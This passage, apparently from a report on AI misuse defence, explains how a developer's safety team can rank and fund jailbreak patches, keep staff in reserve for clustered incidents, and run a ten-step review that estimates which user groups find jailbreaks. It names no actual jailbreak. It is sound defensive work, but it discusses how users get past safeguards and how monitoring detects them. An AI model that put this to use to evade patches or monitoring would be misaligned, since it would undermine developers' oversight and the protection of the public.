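A developer can check which situation it is in by comparing a few very different plans. With five halvings of p in the two-group example, the plans spare from about 870 to 267,600 users, so choosing carefully is worthwhile. Splitting the halvings in proportion to group size would put all five into the large group, which is also the best plan. With only one halving available, the same rule would choose the group where the halving spares fewer users.

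The developer should also keep some of its budget in reserve, because one jailbreak incident can lead to others. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) simulates a company facing cyberattacks that come in bursts. In one illustration, each attack directly triggered 0.6 further attacks on average. Adjusting spending as attacks arrived gave significantly better results than a fixed plan. AI developers cannot hire and train experts within a day, so a useful reserve would consist of people who normally do less urgent work and can move to a patch at short notice.

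### A procedure for a safety team

A safety team could combine these results in a regular review, perhaps weekly, with extra reviews when a serious jailbreak appears.

1. List the known jailbreak families and the groups that have each one. Add an allowance for private groups, using the overlap between forum reports and traffic monitoring to estimate how many families the team has missed.
2. For each group, write down low, middle and high estimates of its size, p, s and h. Note which estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.
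3. Calculate the expected number of finders, np. If it is well above one, look first for ways to detect and patch jailbreaks faster. If it is around one or lower, making jailbreaks harder to find can also have a large effect.
4. List the possible projects, with the staff time and false positives that each would cost. Include larger packages, such as patches for every jailbreak a group is known to have, because some projects are worth little alone.
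5. Estimate the harm that each combination of projects would avert under each set of estimates, count the benefit to each group only once, and subtract the harm from users who would switch to another jailbreak. Then average the results, giving more weight to likelier estimates.
6. Choose the combination with the highest average after subtracting the cost of false positives. If there are too many combinations to check, add projects in order of added benefit per hour, skip any that do not fit, and compare the result with the best single project.
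7. Check the choice against the worst plausible case. If a slightly less effective plan would avoid a disaster, choose that one.
8. Set aside a reserve and practice using it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers run drills before release, so that staff know how to respond when a safeguard fails.
9. Restrict access if the estimated risk is about to exceed the developer's limit and no patch will be ready in time, whatever the ranking says. The estimates behind this decision should be cautious but not extreme, since Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can amount to "crying wolf".
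10. After each patch, compare the predicted fall in harmful use with the actual fall. If the team expected harmful uses to drop from 1,000 a day to 100 and 600 remain, it should find out whether the patch missed variants or users switched to another jailbreak. Missed variants call for a broader patch, while switching means that the other jailbreak should move up the list.
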